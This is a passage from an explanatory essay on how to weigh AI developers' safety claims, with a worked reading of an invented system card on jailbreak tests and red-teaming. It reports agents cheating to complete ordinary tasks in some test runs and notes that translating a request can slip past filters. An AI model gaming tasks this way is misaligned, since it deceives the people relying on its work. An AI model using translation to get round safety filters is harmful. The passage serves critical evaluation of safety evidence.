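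These claims fail in more ordinary ways. The developer might choose easy conversations, define "serious" narrowly or rely on AI judges that make the same mistakes as the model. Users may also start giving the model harder work. Errors can also come in clusters. Salako and Zhao give the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after conditions suddenly change, so thousands of uneventful miles in good weather may be weak evidence of how the car will drive in a storm.

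Outside checks are beginning to cover this area. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures, among other things, how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did so in 8.0 per cent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, which avoids selective disclosure, and keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them. But its researchers wrote the scenarios, so 8 per cent isn't the rate a typical user would see.

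For this kind of claim, a reader can reasonably start from the developer's number and ask how the sample was drawn, rather than presume failure. The reader should go back to presuming failure if the developer extends the claim to people who are trying to cause errors.

### Reading a system card

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Here is an invented passage from one:

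> Our safeguards blocked 99.9 per cent of 5,000 known jailbreaks. Outside experts then spent two weeks attacking a pre-release version and found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The model remains below our threshold for advanced cyber capability. Our filters missed 7 per cent of harmful requests in languages other than English.

The first sentence describes a static test. Nearly every developer can report a similar result, including those whose products were later broken, so it gives a reader who starts from the base rate no reason to change their estimate.

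The second describes a commissioned test and deserves some weight. Skilled, persistent testers have broken 80 to nearly 100 per cent of deployed systems, so a generous starting value for p is 20 per cent. The card gives the test's length in weeks but not the hours worked. If the experts worked for 60 hours and a breakable system takes 40 hours to break on average, d is about 0.78. But they attacked an earlier version, and the card doesn't specify whether they knew how the filters worked, so a cautious reader might lower d to 0.5. The developer also paid the experts and may have controlled what they published, so the reader might set r at 0.8. With these values, the estimate rises from 20 to 29 per cent.

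These inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the starting value. With the same test, a starting value of 5 per cent gives a result of 8 per cent, and a starting value of 50 per cent gives 63 per cent. The choice of comparable past claims, which sets the starting value, therefore matters more here than anything in the passage.

Readers can't judge the claim about cyber capability without the score, the threshold and the token limit. If the model was still improving when the testers stopped it, the score is only a minimum estimate of its capability.

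The last sentence is the most believable in the passage because the developer gains nothing by inventing it. It also weakens the second sentence, because an attacker can translate a request and the developer doesn't say in the card whether the outside experts tried any language other than English.

A buyer who wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries might accept 29 per cent, since a jailbreak would do little harm. A regulator worried about biological weapons would want a higher figure. The regulator could ask the developer to measure d, as Kaur suggests, by having the same experts attack copies of the final system that contain planted weaknesses, though these may be easier to find than natural ones. It could also ask the developer to let the experts publish whatever they find, apart from details that would help an attacker. If the experts found nine in ten of the planted weaknesses,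 reported everything and still could not break the final system, the estimate would rise from 20 per cent to 71 per cent.
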